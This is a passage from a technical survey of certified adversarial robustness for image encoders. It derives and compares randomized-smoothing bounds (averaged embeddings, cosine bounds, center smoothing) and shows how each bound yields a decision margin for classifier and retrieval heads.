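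A better bound has to use another property of the encoder. The example requires embeddings that point in opposite directions, which some encoders, such as ResNet-50, cannot produce because their final features are never negative. For an encoder with nonnegative features, u · f(z) ranges over an interval of width at most √2 · F instead of 2F, so the same proof gives a bound 29% smaller.

A small bound is not evidence of a good encoder, just as a large radius is not evidence of a good classifier. Raising σ shrinks the bound towards zero, but it also makes different images harder to tell apart. The bound is informative only when compared with a margin measured on averaged embeddings at the same noise level.

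### The Gaussian robustness score and the cosine bound

Xia and colleagues start from a measurement on the image in question. Their *Gaussian robustness score* compares the clean embedding with the embeddings of noisy copies:

S(x) = ½ · (1 + E[cos(f(x + ε), f(x))])

The score is 1 if noise never changes the direction of the embedding, and ½ if the noisy embeddings are on average at right angles to the clean one. The rescaling makes scores look better than the cosine similarities they represent. A score of 0.9 means an average cosine of 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

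Assume that every embedding has length 1, and write S for S(x). For every attack of length at most r, Xia and colleagues prove that

cos(f̂(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1

as long as the right-hand side is not negative.

The proof fixes the clean embedding v = f(x) as a reference and gives every point z of image space the score s(z) = ½(1 + v · f(z)), which lies between 0 and 1. Since both vectors have length 1, v · f(z) is their cosine, and the average of s at x is S. At the attacked image, linearity gives the average as

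ŝ(x + δ) = ½ · (1 + v · f̂(x + δ))

Salman's lemma limits how far this average can fall. On the Φ⁻¹ scale it changes by at most r/σ, a limit that depends on the noise level alone and not on the underlying model, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants, points out. Hence

v · f̂(x + δ) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1

Chiang and colleagues had already published this inequality in 2020 for the average of any function with values between two known limits. Setting the limits to −1 and 1 gives the line above.

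The last step divides the inner product by the length of f̂(x + δ) to get a cosine. This length is at most 1 because f̂(x + δ) is a mean of unit vectors, so dividing a positive number by it cannot make the number smaller, and the bound still holds. The positivity condition is necessary here because dividing a negative number by a length below 1 makes it more negative, and the bound can then fail.

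Wu's one-number encoder, with F = 1, shows how badly this can fail. If the clean input is at σ, where S = 0.84, and the attacker moves it by 1.1σ to −0.1σ, the formula and the actual inner product both give −0.08. But the averaged embedding has also shrunk to a length of 0.08, so the cosine is −1. Keeping r below σΦ⁻¹(S), which is 1.75σ when S = 0.96, avoids this.

The printed proof contains two slips. Xia and colleagues state their version of Salman's lemma for S(x) itself, which would mean that neighbouring images always have similar scores. Their scores can differ sharply, because moving x also changes the reference f(x), and a raw encoder's output can jump. The argument itself holds the reference fixed, so the theorem stands. The slope of Φ also has a stray factor of 1/σ, which would change the lemma's constant from 1/σ to 1 if carried through. An earlier version of the paper, *Provable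 Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing*, states the theorem only for σ = 1 and without the positivity condition.

### The radius for a cosine of 0.5

Xia and colleagues report how large an attack can be before the guaranteed cosine falls to 0.5. Setting the bound equal to 0.5 gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) = 0.75, and therefore

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)) ≈ σ · (Φ⁻¹(S) − 0.674)

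For S = 0.96, Φ⁻¹(S) is 1.751 and the radius is about 1.08σ. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, this radius corresponds to an attack of length 0.27.

| Score S | Average cosine under noise | Guaranteed cosine, attack of 0.5σ | Guaranteed cosine, attack of σ | Radius for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.14 | none | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.27 | none | 0.17σ |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.61σ |
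| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.08σ |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.65σ |

An image with a score of 0.75 or less gets no certified radius. Above 0.75, small gains in the score increase the radius substantially. For example, raising the score from 0.96 to 0.99 increases the radius by more than half.

Adding noise can enlarge or shrink the certified radius, because R is proportional to σ for a fixed score S, but S falls as σ rises. Suppose an image has a score of 0.96 at some noise level. If doubling the noise lowers the score to 0.90, the radius grows by 13%, but if the score drops to 0.85, the radius shrinks by a third. The best noise level therefore depends on the encoder and the image, and one has to find it by measurement.

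A cosine of 0.5 is also a loose requirement, because it lets the embedding turn by 60 degrees. The resulting radius is a reasonable way to compare encoders, but it does not show that any particular head is safe. If a head needs a cosine of at least c, the 0.75 in the formula becomes (1 + c)/2. With S = 0.96, the radius is 0.47σ for a required cosine of 0.8 and 0.11σ for 0.9. Above 0.92, the theorem guarantees nothing even for an unattacked image, because the averaged embedding may already differ that much from the clean one.

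### Estimating the average and the score

As with vote shares, an operator can only estimate f̂ and S from samples, so both guarantees need an allowance for sampling error. For an embedding of k numbers, Wu and colleagues prove that the mean of n noisy embeddings lies within

F · √(8 ln((k + 1)/α) / (3n))

of f̂(x), with probability at least 1 − α. With F = 1, k = 768 and α = 0.001, the error is at most 0.06 for 10,000 copies and 0.02 for 100,000. The dimension has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. A standard inequality for functions of independent samples, McDiarmid's, removes it altogether and gives a slightly smaller error:

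F · (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))) / √n

With the same α and F this is 0.047 for 10,000 copies and 0.015 for 100,000.

The distance bound applies to exact averages, but a live system only estimates the averages for the clean and attacked images. The two estimates can therefore differ by up to the bound plus twice the sampling error, which matters when margins are small. Wu and colleagues certified image search at σ = 1 and had to allow for sampling error in gallery images as well as queries. They lost 14% of the queries to this allowance alone at 10,000 copies per image, and about 4% at 100,000. Processing one image with 100,000 copies took about three minutes.

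Pautov and colleagues point out a subtler error. Averaging the distances from a fixed point c to several sample means overestimates, on average, the distance from f̂(x) to c, because scatter pushes the sample means away from c. They instead compute two sample means, m₁ and m₂, from independent noise samples and take the inner product (m₁ − c) · (m₂ − c), whose expected value is exactly the squared distance from f̂(x) to c.

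The score S is easier to estimate because it is the mean of a single number between 0 and 1, but the certificate needs a lower confidence bound on S rather than the plain estimate. Xia and colleagues average over 10,000 noisy copies. In describing their experiments, they mention a confidence bound for the voting method they compare against, but not for their own score. For 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality turns a measured score of 0.96 into a lower bound of 0.941, which reduces the radius for a cosine of 0.5 from 1.08σ to 0.89σ.

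Converting the scores to random bits recovers most of the loss. Each noisy copy gets a bit that equals 1 with probability equal to that copy's score. Each bit is 1 with overall probability S, so the Clopper–Pearson bound for counting votes applies to the number of ones. If 9,600 of the 10,000 bits are 1, the lower bound is 0.954 and the radius is 1.01σ. The gain is larger for very stable images: if every noisy copy scores 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of at most 1.41σ, while the random bits give 2.52σ.

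### Choosing between the two bounds

The distance bound depends only on F, σ and r, so a provider can compute it before seeing any images, and it holds for every pair of images. However, it is no tighter for an image whose embedding barely reacts to noise. The averaged embedding's slope at x is the covariance between the noisy embeddings and the noise, divided by σ², so it cannot exceed √(F² − ‖f̂(x)‖²)/σ. If unit embeddings average to a vector of length 0.92, the slope at that image is at most 0.39/σ, about half the universal constant. A certificate based on this slope would also need a limit on how fast the slope can grow between x and x + δ, which neither Wu and colleagues nor Pautov and colleagues provide.

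The cosine bound does account for stability, because its formula includes S. It can be compared with the distance bound on v · f̂(x + δ), the inner product of the clean image's raw embedding and the attacked image's averaged embedding. When S = 0.96, this inner product is 0.92 at δ = 0. The distance bound guarantees only that it falls by no more than the distance the averaged embedding can move.

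| Length of attack | Guaranteed inner product, distance bound | Guaranteed inner product, cosine bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 0.5σ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| σ | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The advantage shrinks as the score falls. At S = 0.6 and an attack of 0.25σ, both methods guarantee an inner product of roughly zero.

The bounds also connect different vectors, which affects how a system can use them. The distance bound connects the averaged embeddings of two images, so it suits a system that averages every image, including those on which its owner measured the margins. It is also symmetric, so given a received image that someone may have altered, it limits how far the averaged embedding of the unknown original can be from that of the received image.

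The cosine bound limits how far the averaged embedding of the attacked image can be from the *raw* embedding of the clean one. This is convenient for an operator whose heads already work on raw embeddings, because the clean image's raw embedding is what those heads would have received without the attack. But computing the score S(x) requires the clean image. If the operator computes it on a received image instead, the guarantee is that the original's averaged embedding is near the received image's raw embedding.

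The proof holds for any vector v of length 1, not only the raw embedding, provided the operator fixes v before drawing the noisy copies that estimate the score. A good choice is the direction of the averaged embedding, estimated from a separate first batch of copies. This direction has the largest inner product with f̂(x), so apart from the first batch's sampling error the score becomes ½(1 + ‖f̂(x)‖), which is never lower than the score with the raw embedding. If f̂(x) has length 0.95 and its inner product with the raw embedding is 0.92, the score rises from 0.96 to 0.975 and the radius for a cosine of 0.5 rises from 1.08σ to 1.29σ. The guarantee then compares averaged embeddings with each other, as the distance bound does, and still gives stable images a larger radius.

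## Certifying an output by the ball that holds most noisy outputs

Averaging requires outputs with a limited length and a meaningful mean, and some outputs have neither. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which smooths forecasts of people's movements, has to clamp the forecasts to a maximum range. A mean can also mislead when noise makes a model switch between different answers. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that may either turn at once or wait, where the mean of the two forecasts matches neither.

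Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, replace the mean with the centre of a ball. The smoothed output is

c(x) = the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the noisy outputs f(x + ε)

A ball of radius R around z contains every output within distance R of z. The distance d can be any symmetric measure that obeys the triangle inequality, d(a, b) ≤ d(a, y) + d(y, b), so the outputs can be boxes or whole images as well as vectors.

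Outputs outside the ball can be arbitrarily far away without affecting its centre, so this method needs no length limit F. Unlike a coordinate-by-coordinate median, the centre does not depend on the choice of axes. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) prove in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that rotating or reflecting all the outputs rotates or reflects the centre in the same way.

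### Two balls that must overlap

Fix an attack budget r. Let R be a radius such that the ball of radius R around c(x) holds more than half of the noisy outputs of every attacked image x′ within the budget. Then d(c(x), c(x′)) ≤ 2R, for the following reasons:

1. The smallest ball that holds half of the outputs for x′ has its centre at c(x′). Its radius is at most R, because the ball around c(x) already holds more than half of those outputs.
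2. One ball holds at least half of the outputs for x′ and the other holds more than half. The shares add up to more than 1, so the balls have some point y in common.
3. By the triangle inequality, d(c(x), c(x′)) ≤ d(c(x), y) + d(y, c(x′)) ≤ R + R.

We find R by scoring each point of image space 1 if its output falls inside the ball around c(x), and 0 otherwise. If the average score at x is p, then by Cohen's half-space argument the average after an attack of length r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This bound exceeds one half when p is greater than Φ(r/σ), so for an attack of length σ the ball must hold just over 84% of the outputs for the clean image.

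Majority voting is the special case where d is 0 for two equal class labels and 1 for different ones. The centre is then the winning class, and the output provably stays the same for attacks shorter than Cohen's radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

### Finding the centre from samples

A real system has only a finite sample of outputs, and finding the exact smallest ball can be computationally infeasible. Kumar and Goldstein therefore allow a slack Δ in the share of outputs and approximate the centre:

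1. Run the model on n noisy copies. For each output, compute the median distance to all the outputs, and choose the output with the smallest median as the centre. That median is the radius of the ball.
2. Run the model on n fresh copies and count the share ρ that falls inside the ball.
3. Subtract an allowance for sampling error, Δ₁ = √(ln(2/α₁)/(2n)). Return the centre if ρ − Δ₁ is at least ½ − Δ and Δ₁ is no larger than Δ. Otherwise abstain.

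The chosen ball's radius is at most twice as large as necessary. If the smallest ball that would suffice has radius s, any two outputs inside it are at most 2s apart, so a ball of radius 2s around any one of them covers all the others.

Step 2 uses fresh copies for the same reason as Cohen's algorithm does. With the paper's usual settings (n = 10,000, α₁ = 0.005, Δ = 0.05), the allowance is 0.017 and the centre passes if at least 46.7% of the fresh outputs fall inside the ball. The ball holds half of the first batch by construction, so the fresh share should be close to a half for any image. An attacker therefore has little influence on this check, whereas an attacker can force abstentions under majority voting.

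### The certificate and its factor of three

To certify the output for attacks of length up to r, the operator draws m more noisy copies and measures the distance from each output to the centre. The certificate uses a quantile of these distances:

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + r/σ)

q = p + √(ln(1/α₂)/(2m))

Let R̂ be the q-quantile of the measured distances. The output then changes by at most 3R̂. The ball of radius R̂ around the clean centre contributes R̂, and the attacked image's ball contributes up to 2R̂ because the ball around its approximate centre may have twice the smallest possible radius. For Euclidean distance, Kumar and Goldstein point to an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal ball, which would reduce the factor from three to nearly two.

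With r = σ and Δ = 0.05, p = Φ(1 + Φ⁻¹(0.55)) = Φ(1.126) = 0.870. With a million copies and α₂ = 0.005, the sampling allowance adds 0.002 to p, so R̂ is about the 87th percentile of the distances. If 87% of the noisy outputs lie within 0.1 of the centre, no attack of length σ can move the smoothed output by more than 0.3.

| Length of attack | Percentile needed, 10,000 copies | Percentile needed, 1,000,000 copies |
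|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| σ | 88.6 | 87.1 |
| 1.5σ | 96.4 | 95.0 |
| 2σ | 99.95 | 98.5 |
| 2.5σ | none suffices | 99.7 |

The method cannot certify an attack once q exceeds 1, which happens at about 2.0σ with 10,000 copies and 2.8σ with a million.

The two failure probabilities add up to 1%. The proof treats each attacked image separately, because the system draws new noise for each one, although the theorem is worded as if a single 99% event covered all attacks at once. Even when the certificate is sound, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times could get as many as five outputs outside the bound on average.

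The certification algorithm takes the attack size as an input and returns an output change, whereas Cohen's algorithm returns a radius. In practice this is a small inconvenience. The inequality behind q (Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz) holds for all quantiles at once, so one stored list of distances gives valid bounds for every attack size. An operator can also work backwards from the largest tolerable change t. If a share q of the distances are at most t/3, and p is q minus the sampling allowance, the certified radius is

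σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ))

With 10,000 copies, 90% of them within t/3 and Δ = 0.05, this radius is 1.07σ.

### What cosine distance costs

Cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), violates the triangle inequality. For vectors of length 1 it equals half the squared Euclidean distance, and squaring can make a two-step route look shorter than the direct one. A relaxed inequality still holds:

d(a, b) ≤ γ · (d(a, y) + d(y, b)), with γ = 2

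The proof uses the relaxation twice, to compare the approximate ball with the best one and to join the two balls. Kumar and Goldstein show that the practical factor becomes γ(1 + 2γ), which is 3 for an ordinary distance (γ = 1) and 10 for γ = 2.

For embeddings, using the angle between vectors avoids this looser bound. Unlike cosine distance, the angle obeys the triangle inequality, and it ranks pairs of vectors in the same order, so the centre and the quantile do not change. Suppose the required share of noisy embeddings lies within a cosine distance of 0.1, an angle of 26 degrees. The relaxed inequality bounds the cosine distance at 1.0, which allows a right angle. Tripling the angle gives a bound of 78 degrees, so the cosine is at least 0.22.

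### Boxes, generated images and autoencoders

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on fifty random examples per setting. Each took one to three minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

| Model | Output distance | Attack lengths | Copies for the centre (per batch) | Copies for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector, photographs of celebrities | 1 − overlap of boxes | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
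| Image generator (BigGAN) | Perceptual distance | 0.01 to 0.05 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Autoencoders, small images | Total variation | 0.2 to 1.0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The face detector gave the clearest result. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. With σ set to half the attack length, the median certified change over the fifty images stayed below 0.2, which means the attacked box overlaps the clean one by at least 80%. Up to half the images may have weaker guarantees. Even so, this result is hard to achieve, because at an attack length of twice σ with 10,000 noisy copies, only about five of the measured distances may exceed R̂. Because of the factor of three, nearly all the noisy boxes for a typical image must have overlapped the central box by more than 93%.

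For a fixed attack length, less noise gave tighter certificates. Halving σ raises the required percentile but also narrows the spread of the outputs, and in these experiments the second effect was larger.

For the image generator, the attacker changes the 128 numbers that the model turns into a picture. The perceptual distance is a weighted sum of squared differences between network features, so the factor is 10, and the certified change grew faster with attack length than in the other experiments. The paper lists Δ = 0.8 for this test. This value is outside the permitted range of 0 to ½ and may be a misprint for 0.08.

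The autoencoders compress and rebuild handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Kumar and Goldstein also certified them in Euclidean distance and compared the results with a bound for averaged outputs. At an attack length of 2σ, that bound was 19.04 for digits and 37.69 for photographs, and center smoothing gave smaller bounds at every attack length tested. However, the averaging bound is a single value that covers all images, while center smoothing measures each image separately, so part of its advantage comes from this difference. The general formula they quote for averaging is sound for pixel values between 0 and 1, but it can give a bound that is too small by a factor of two for embeddings whose coordinates take both signs.

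These autoencoders had been trained on noisy images. Without that training, which is the more relevant case for a frozen encoder, the certificates were worse but not trivial.

In a later test, Schuchardt and colleagues certified a network that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms. The average certified change was 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average error. But the noise level was one femtometre and the largest attacks were two femtometres, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the length of a chemical bond.

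### Center smoothing or averaging

Unbounded outputs are the strongest reason to choose center smoothing, although averaging no longer strictly requires a bound. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify the mean of a single unbounded number from its variance C under noise. The mean moves by less than t for attacks up to

σ · √(ln(1 + t²/C))

If t equals the standard deviation of the output, this is 0.83σ. C is difficult to estimate because a sample may miss a rare, enormous output that dominates the true variance. A reliable upper limit on C therefore needs some assumption about extreme values. Center smoothing needs no such assumption because it relies on a quantile.

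For embeddings of length 1, the choice depends on the size of the attack. Suppose every noisy embedding lies 20 degrees from the centre, and use that centre as the fixed reference vector in the cosine bound for averaged embeddings. Ignoring sampling error in the averages, the guarantees are:

| Length of attack | Largest angle, averaging | Largest angle, center smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 26° | 60° |
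| 0.5σ | 34° | 60° |
| σ | 52° | 60° |
| 1.5σ | 73° | 60° |
| 2σ | none | 60° |

Averaging is much better for small attacks because its bound shrinks with the attack. The center-smoothing bound never falls below three times the 55th percentile of the distances, even for an attack of length zero. Center smoothing does better against large attacks, which can move many noisy embeddings far away and shift the mean with them, while the majority still keeps the centre from moving far. Real distances vary, so the values in the last column would normally rise with the attack.

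Using one of the samples as the centre makes the ball larger than necessary for embeddings. If noise scatters them in many unrelated directions, two embeddings that each lie 20 degrees from the middle are about 28 degrees apart, so tripling the radius gives 84 degrees instead of 60. An operator can avoid this by adding the mean of the first batch, rescaled to length 1, to the list of candidate centres. The factor of three still holds because all the samples remain on the list, so the chosen ball is never larger than before.

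Center smoothing also takes more computation. Each live image requires two batches, or 20,000 encoder passes at the paper's usual settings. Comparing all pairs of 10,000 outputs takes about 100 million distance calculations. For large outputs, Kumar and Goldstein draw about 30 candidate centres and compare only those with the rest, which takes 300,000 calculations. The chance that all 30 candidates miss the best ball is below one in a billion, and for an ordinary distance the factor remains three.

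Neither method works well when the noisy outputs split almost evenly between two answers. The mean falls between them, while center smoothing returns one of them with a bound of up to three times the distance to the other. Figueiredo and colleagues instead group the noisy outputs into clusters, smooth each cluster and pick one at random in proportion to its size. In a drone-control test, their method reduced collisions by 90% compared with earlier smoothing, but it suits only tasks where any of several answers is acceptable.

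Any head that relies on the bound must receive the centre as its input, not the raw embedding. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) passes the centre to a classifier that is itself smoothed.

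## Turning an embedding guarantee into a decision guarantee

An encoder that returns the same vector for every image has a Gaussian robustness score of 1 and a perfect feature certificate at every radius, because no attack can change its embedding. But a caption search built on it gives every image the same caption.

Even with a useful encoder, a strong certificate on the embedding may not guarantee the decision. If the certificate keeps the embedding within a ball of radius 0.01 but the head's decision changes 0.005 from the centre, part of the ball is on the wrong side of the boundary.

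To certify a decision we therefore also need the margin m, the distance to the nearest boundary. If the head works on averaged embeddings and m is the averaged embedding's margin, the distance bound shows that the decision is safe for attacks shorter than

r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + m/(4F))

where F is still the largest possible length of an embedding. Geometry supplies m for several common heads.

### Linear classifiers and prototypes

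A linear classifier gives class k the score w_k · z + b_k, where z is the embedding, w_k a vector of weights and b_k a constant. The points where the winning class y ties with class k form a flat surface, or plane, at right angles to w_y − w_k. Moving z straight towards that plane lowers the score gap by ‖w_y − w_k‖₂ per unit of distance, so the distance to the plane is

m_k = ((w_y − w_k) · z + b_y − b_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖₂

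The margin is the smallest m_k over all rival classes, and the runner-up doesn't always have the smallest m_k. Suppose the runner-up trails by 0.2 and its weights differ from the winner's by a vector of length 2, while a third class trails by 0.3 with a difference of length 6. The runner-up's plane is 0.1 away, while the third class's plane is only 0.05 away.

A nearest-prototype classifier represents each class by one point c_k, usually the mean embedding of a few labelled examples, and picks the class with the closest point. When we subtract two squared distances, the term ‖z‖² cancels:

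‖z − c_k‖² − ‖z − c_y‖² = 2(c_y − c_k) · z + ‖c_k‖² − ‖c_y‖²

The right-hand side is linear in z, so the boundary is again a plane. The difference shrinks by 2‖c_k − c_y‖ per unit of movement towards it, which gives

m_k = (‖z − c_k‖² − ‖z − c_y‖²) / (2‖c_k − c_y‖)

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the same formula and takes the minimum over all rival prototypes. It also applies the formula without an encoder, with prototypes in raw pixel space. On handwritten digits, this certified more images at large Euclidean radii than randomised smoothing did, but classifiers of this kind are not competitive on small colour photographs.

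Pautov and colleagues print a different denominator, 2‖c₂ − c₁‖², in their theorem, their algorithm and the last line of the proof in their appendix. The steps just before that line contradict it. There, 2(c₂ − c₁) · Δ equals the difference of squared distances, where Δ is the shortest move to the boundary. Since Δ has length γ and points along c₂ − c₁, the left-hand side is 2γ‖c₂ − c₁‖, and solving for γ gives the denominator 2‖c₂ − c₁‖. A check of units also rules out the square, because doubling every embedding should double γ but leaves the printed expression unchanged.

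The printed value is the true margin divided by the distance between the prototypes. It understates the margin, which is safe, when the prototypes are more than 1 apart, and overstates it when they are closer. For example, if an embedding sits exactly on its own prototype and the rival prototype is 0.5 away, the boundary is halfway between them, at 0.25, but the printed formula gives 0.5. Prototypes of unit-length embeddings are never more than 2 apart, so the formula can understate a margin by at most half, but there is no limit to how far it can overstate one. The overstatement is worst for classes that look alike, such as the bird species in one of the paper's test sets. Anyone relying on the paper's certified accuracies should first check which formula the code uses.

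The algorithm also measures the margin against only one rival, the second-closest prototype. Suppose an embedding is at 0 on a line, its own prototype is at 0.5, and the rivals are at 0.6 and −0.7. The boundary with the second-closest prototype is at 0.55, but the boundary with the farther rival is at −0.1, more than five times closer to the embedding.

### Nearest neighbours

In image search, each class may have several gallery images, and the search succeeds if the one nearest to the query belongs to the query's class. Wu and colleagues define d as the distance from the query to the nearest gallery image of any other class, minus the distance to the nearest image of its own class. If the query's embedding moves by t, the distance to another class shrinks by at most t and the distance to its own class grows by at most t. The nearest image therefore still has the right class as long as t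 is less than d/2. Using d/2 as the margin in the distance bound gives their radius:

r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F))

Half the gap is a safe margin but often a small one. A more accurate method keeps the nearest image of the query's own class fixed and treats it and every rival image as prototypes. The margin is then the smallest distance from the query to a plane midway between the fixed image and a rival. Voráček and Hein prove that this is never worse than half the gap. Suppose the nearest image of the query's own class is 0.6 away, the nearest rival is 0.8 away, and the two images are 0.7 apart. Half the gap is 0.1, but the plane is 0.2 away. With F = 1, the certified radius rises from 0.13σ to 0.25σ. The two margins are equal only when the query lies on the line segment between the two images.

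Sampling error also reduces the margin. Wu and colleagues subtract four sampling errors from the measured gap to cover both the gallery and the query, a total of 0.068 at their settings (100,000 copies, embeddings of 128 numbers, α = 0.01). An operator can subtract less by defining the gallery as the stored estimates, because the live search uses those vectors. Only the query's error then counts, once for each of the two distances, and the total falls to 0.032.

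An attacker may also tamper with the labelled examples used to build the head. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* applies the averaged-embedding bound to an attacker who may alter up to T of these examples, each by a perturbation of length at most r. The bound limits how much each altered example's distance to the test image can change. The head discards the largest and smallest distances in each class before combining the rest. The certificate holds if the winning class still wins however the T alterations are divided among the classes.

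With seven altered examples, this method certifies 48% of test images on a benchmark drawn from ImageNet, while competing methods certify none. The comparison is uneven because the competing methods guard against an attacker who can replace an example completely. The certificate also assumes a clean test image, so it would have to be extended to cover an attack on both the examples and the test image.

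### Caption search

Caption search compares directions, so let the image embedding z and the caption embeddings t_k all have length 1. Caption k has the score a_k = z · t_k, which makes caption search a linear classifier without constants. If two captions have cosine similarity ρ with each other, they are √(2(1 − ρ)) apart, and the margin against caption k is

m_k = (a_y − a_k) / √(2(1 − ρ))

For example, suppose the winning caption scores 0.30, a rival scores 0.27, and their similarity is 0.82. The two captions are then 0.6 apart, so the margin is 0.03/0.6 = 0.05. Similar captions have similar scores, which makes the score difference small, but dividing by the short distance between them partly offsets this.

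Xia and colleagues turn this margin into a requirement on the cosine. Every boundary plane passes through the origin, so the sine of the angle between z and the nearest plane is m. The direction on that plane closest to z therefore has a cosine of √(1 − m²) with z. If the attacked image's averaged embedding is certain to have a higher cosine than this with the clean embedding, the winning caption cannot change. Combining this threshold with their cosine bound gives the radius

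r = σ · (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + √(1 − m²))/2))

Here m is the margin of the clean image's raw embedding and S is the Gaussian robustness score. The threshold is never negative, so the condition that the cosine bound must be positive holds automatically.

They also prove a more general bound on the similarity to a single target vector. If the clean embedding makes an angle α with the target and the attack turns the embedding by an angle Δ, the new angle to the target is at most α + Δ. This is useful when a task has only one target, but applying it separately to two captions wastes much of the margin. In the example above, the embedding makes angles of 72.5° and 74.3° with the two captions. Separate bounds can no longer rule out a change of order once the embedding turns by 0.9°, although it would have to turn by 2.9° to reach the plane. The separate bounds are looser because they assume the worst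 movement for each caption, and no single movement is the worst for both.

The same planes give a margin for a search that returns five captions. A caption that now ranks first stays on the list until five rivals outrank it. For that to happen, the embedding would have to cross five planes, so the fifth-smallest m_k is a valid margin.

A reader of such a certificate should check which vector is z. In their ImageNet test, Xia and colleagues train a small head that outputs a normalised vector, which they compare with learned class prototypes. They appear to smooth the head's output, in which case the certificate applies only to that head and cannot be reused for other tasks. Their caption-retrieval test uses the encoder's own embedding.

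### Smoothing the score difference directly

The distance and cosine bounds limit how far the embedding can move in any direction, and we then check whether that movement could reach the boundary. But if the boundary is a plane, only movement at right angles to it matters, and we can measure that with a single number and smooth that number on its own.

Let u be the vector of length 1 at right angles to the plane, pointing towards the winning side. For a caption search, u is t_y − t_k divided by its length. If embeddings have length 1, the number u · f(x + ε) lies between −1 and 1 for every noisy copy. Its mean is u · f̂(x), which is exactly the averaged embedding's margin m. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean becomes (1 + m)/2, and a tie corresponds to 1/2. By Salman's lemma, an attack of length r lowers the mean by at most r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and Φ⁻¹(1/2) is 0. The decision is therefore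 safe for attacks shorter than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹((1 + m)/2)

With several rivals, the smallest margin gives the radius. Linear classifiers and prototypes usually have planes that miss the origin. For a plane u · z + b = 0 and embeddings of length at most F, the same argument gives

r = σ · (Φ⁻¹((F + u · f̂(x))/(2F)) − Φ⁻¹((F − b)/(2F)))

and the operator takes the smallest radius over all rivals.

This radius is larger than the one from the distance bound, unless the averaged embedding and the plane lie on opposite sides of the origin and equally far from it, in which case the two radii are equal. Both calculations use the same averaged embedding, so there is no reason to prefer the distance bound for flat boundaries.

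Kumar, Levine and colleagues had already certified averaged scores in this way for ordinary classifiers in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). The quantities they smoothed included the gap between a class's confidence score and the highest score of any other class.

### Four routes compared

The table compares these three methods with a majority vote in two constructed cases. All embeddings have length 1, and there is one rival, whose boundary passes through the origin. The clean and averaged embeddings have the same margin. The signed distances from the noisy embeddings to the boundary follow a bell curve, and "spread" is its standard deviation. The figures ignore sampling error, except for the cap that 100,000 copies put on the majority vote.

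| Route | Margin 0.05, spread 0.03 | Margin 0.5, spread 0.1, mean cosine 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.67σ | 3.8σ (the cap) |
| Averaged score difference | 0.063σ | 0.67σ |
| Distance bound | 0.063σ | 0.64σ |
| Cosine bound | none unless the mean cosine exceeds 0.99875 | 0.25σ |

At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.063σ is a Euclidean distance of 0.016. An attacker would reach that distance by changing 16 colour values by one step each on the scale from 0 to 255. The vote's radius of 0.42 covers one-step changes to about 11,000 values.

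The vote and the averaged score give very different radii because they divide the margin by different numbers. A noisy copy votes for the rival only if the noise carries its embedding across the boundary. With a margin of 0.05 and a spread of 0.03, the boundary is 1.67 standard deviations away, so 95% of the copies vote for the right answer. The vote's radius is thus σ times the margin divided by the spread. For small margins, the averaged score's radius is roughly σ times the margin divided by 0.80. The 0.80 comes from the worst-case encoder, which jumps between two opposite embeddings. Such an encoder can have the same average as one whose noisy embeddings all have margins close to 0.05, so a formula that uses only the average must hold for both. In this example, the vote's radius is about 27 times larger because the spread is that much smaller than 0.80.

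The spread depends on how smooth the encoder is. As *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains, a score with a small Lipschitz constant varies little under noise. If u · f has Lipschitz constant K, its spread is at most Kσ. In the bell-curve case, the vote's radius is then at least m/K, the radius we could certify if we knew K. The vote therefore benefits from a smooth encoder without anyone having to calculate its Lipschitz constant.

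An averaged score can recover some of this benefit if we keep the whole distribution of scores. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class classifier that gives its top class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. The average alone certifies a radius of 0.13σ, but no attack can change that average, because the score never varies. Their certificate bounds the share of copies above each score level and applies the half-space argument to each level separately. In the first constructed case, an exactly known distribution would give 1.67σ, the same as the vote. With 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the radius is about 0.6σ, because their inequality has to allow for 0.6% of the copies having the lowest possible score. This is still ten times the radius from the average alone. However, the distribution depends on u, and therefore on the head. Calculating it also requires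 the individual noisy embeddings, which are enough to take a vote instead.

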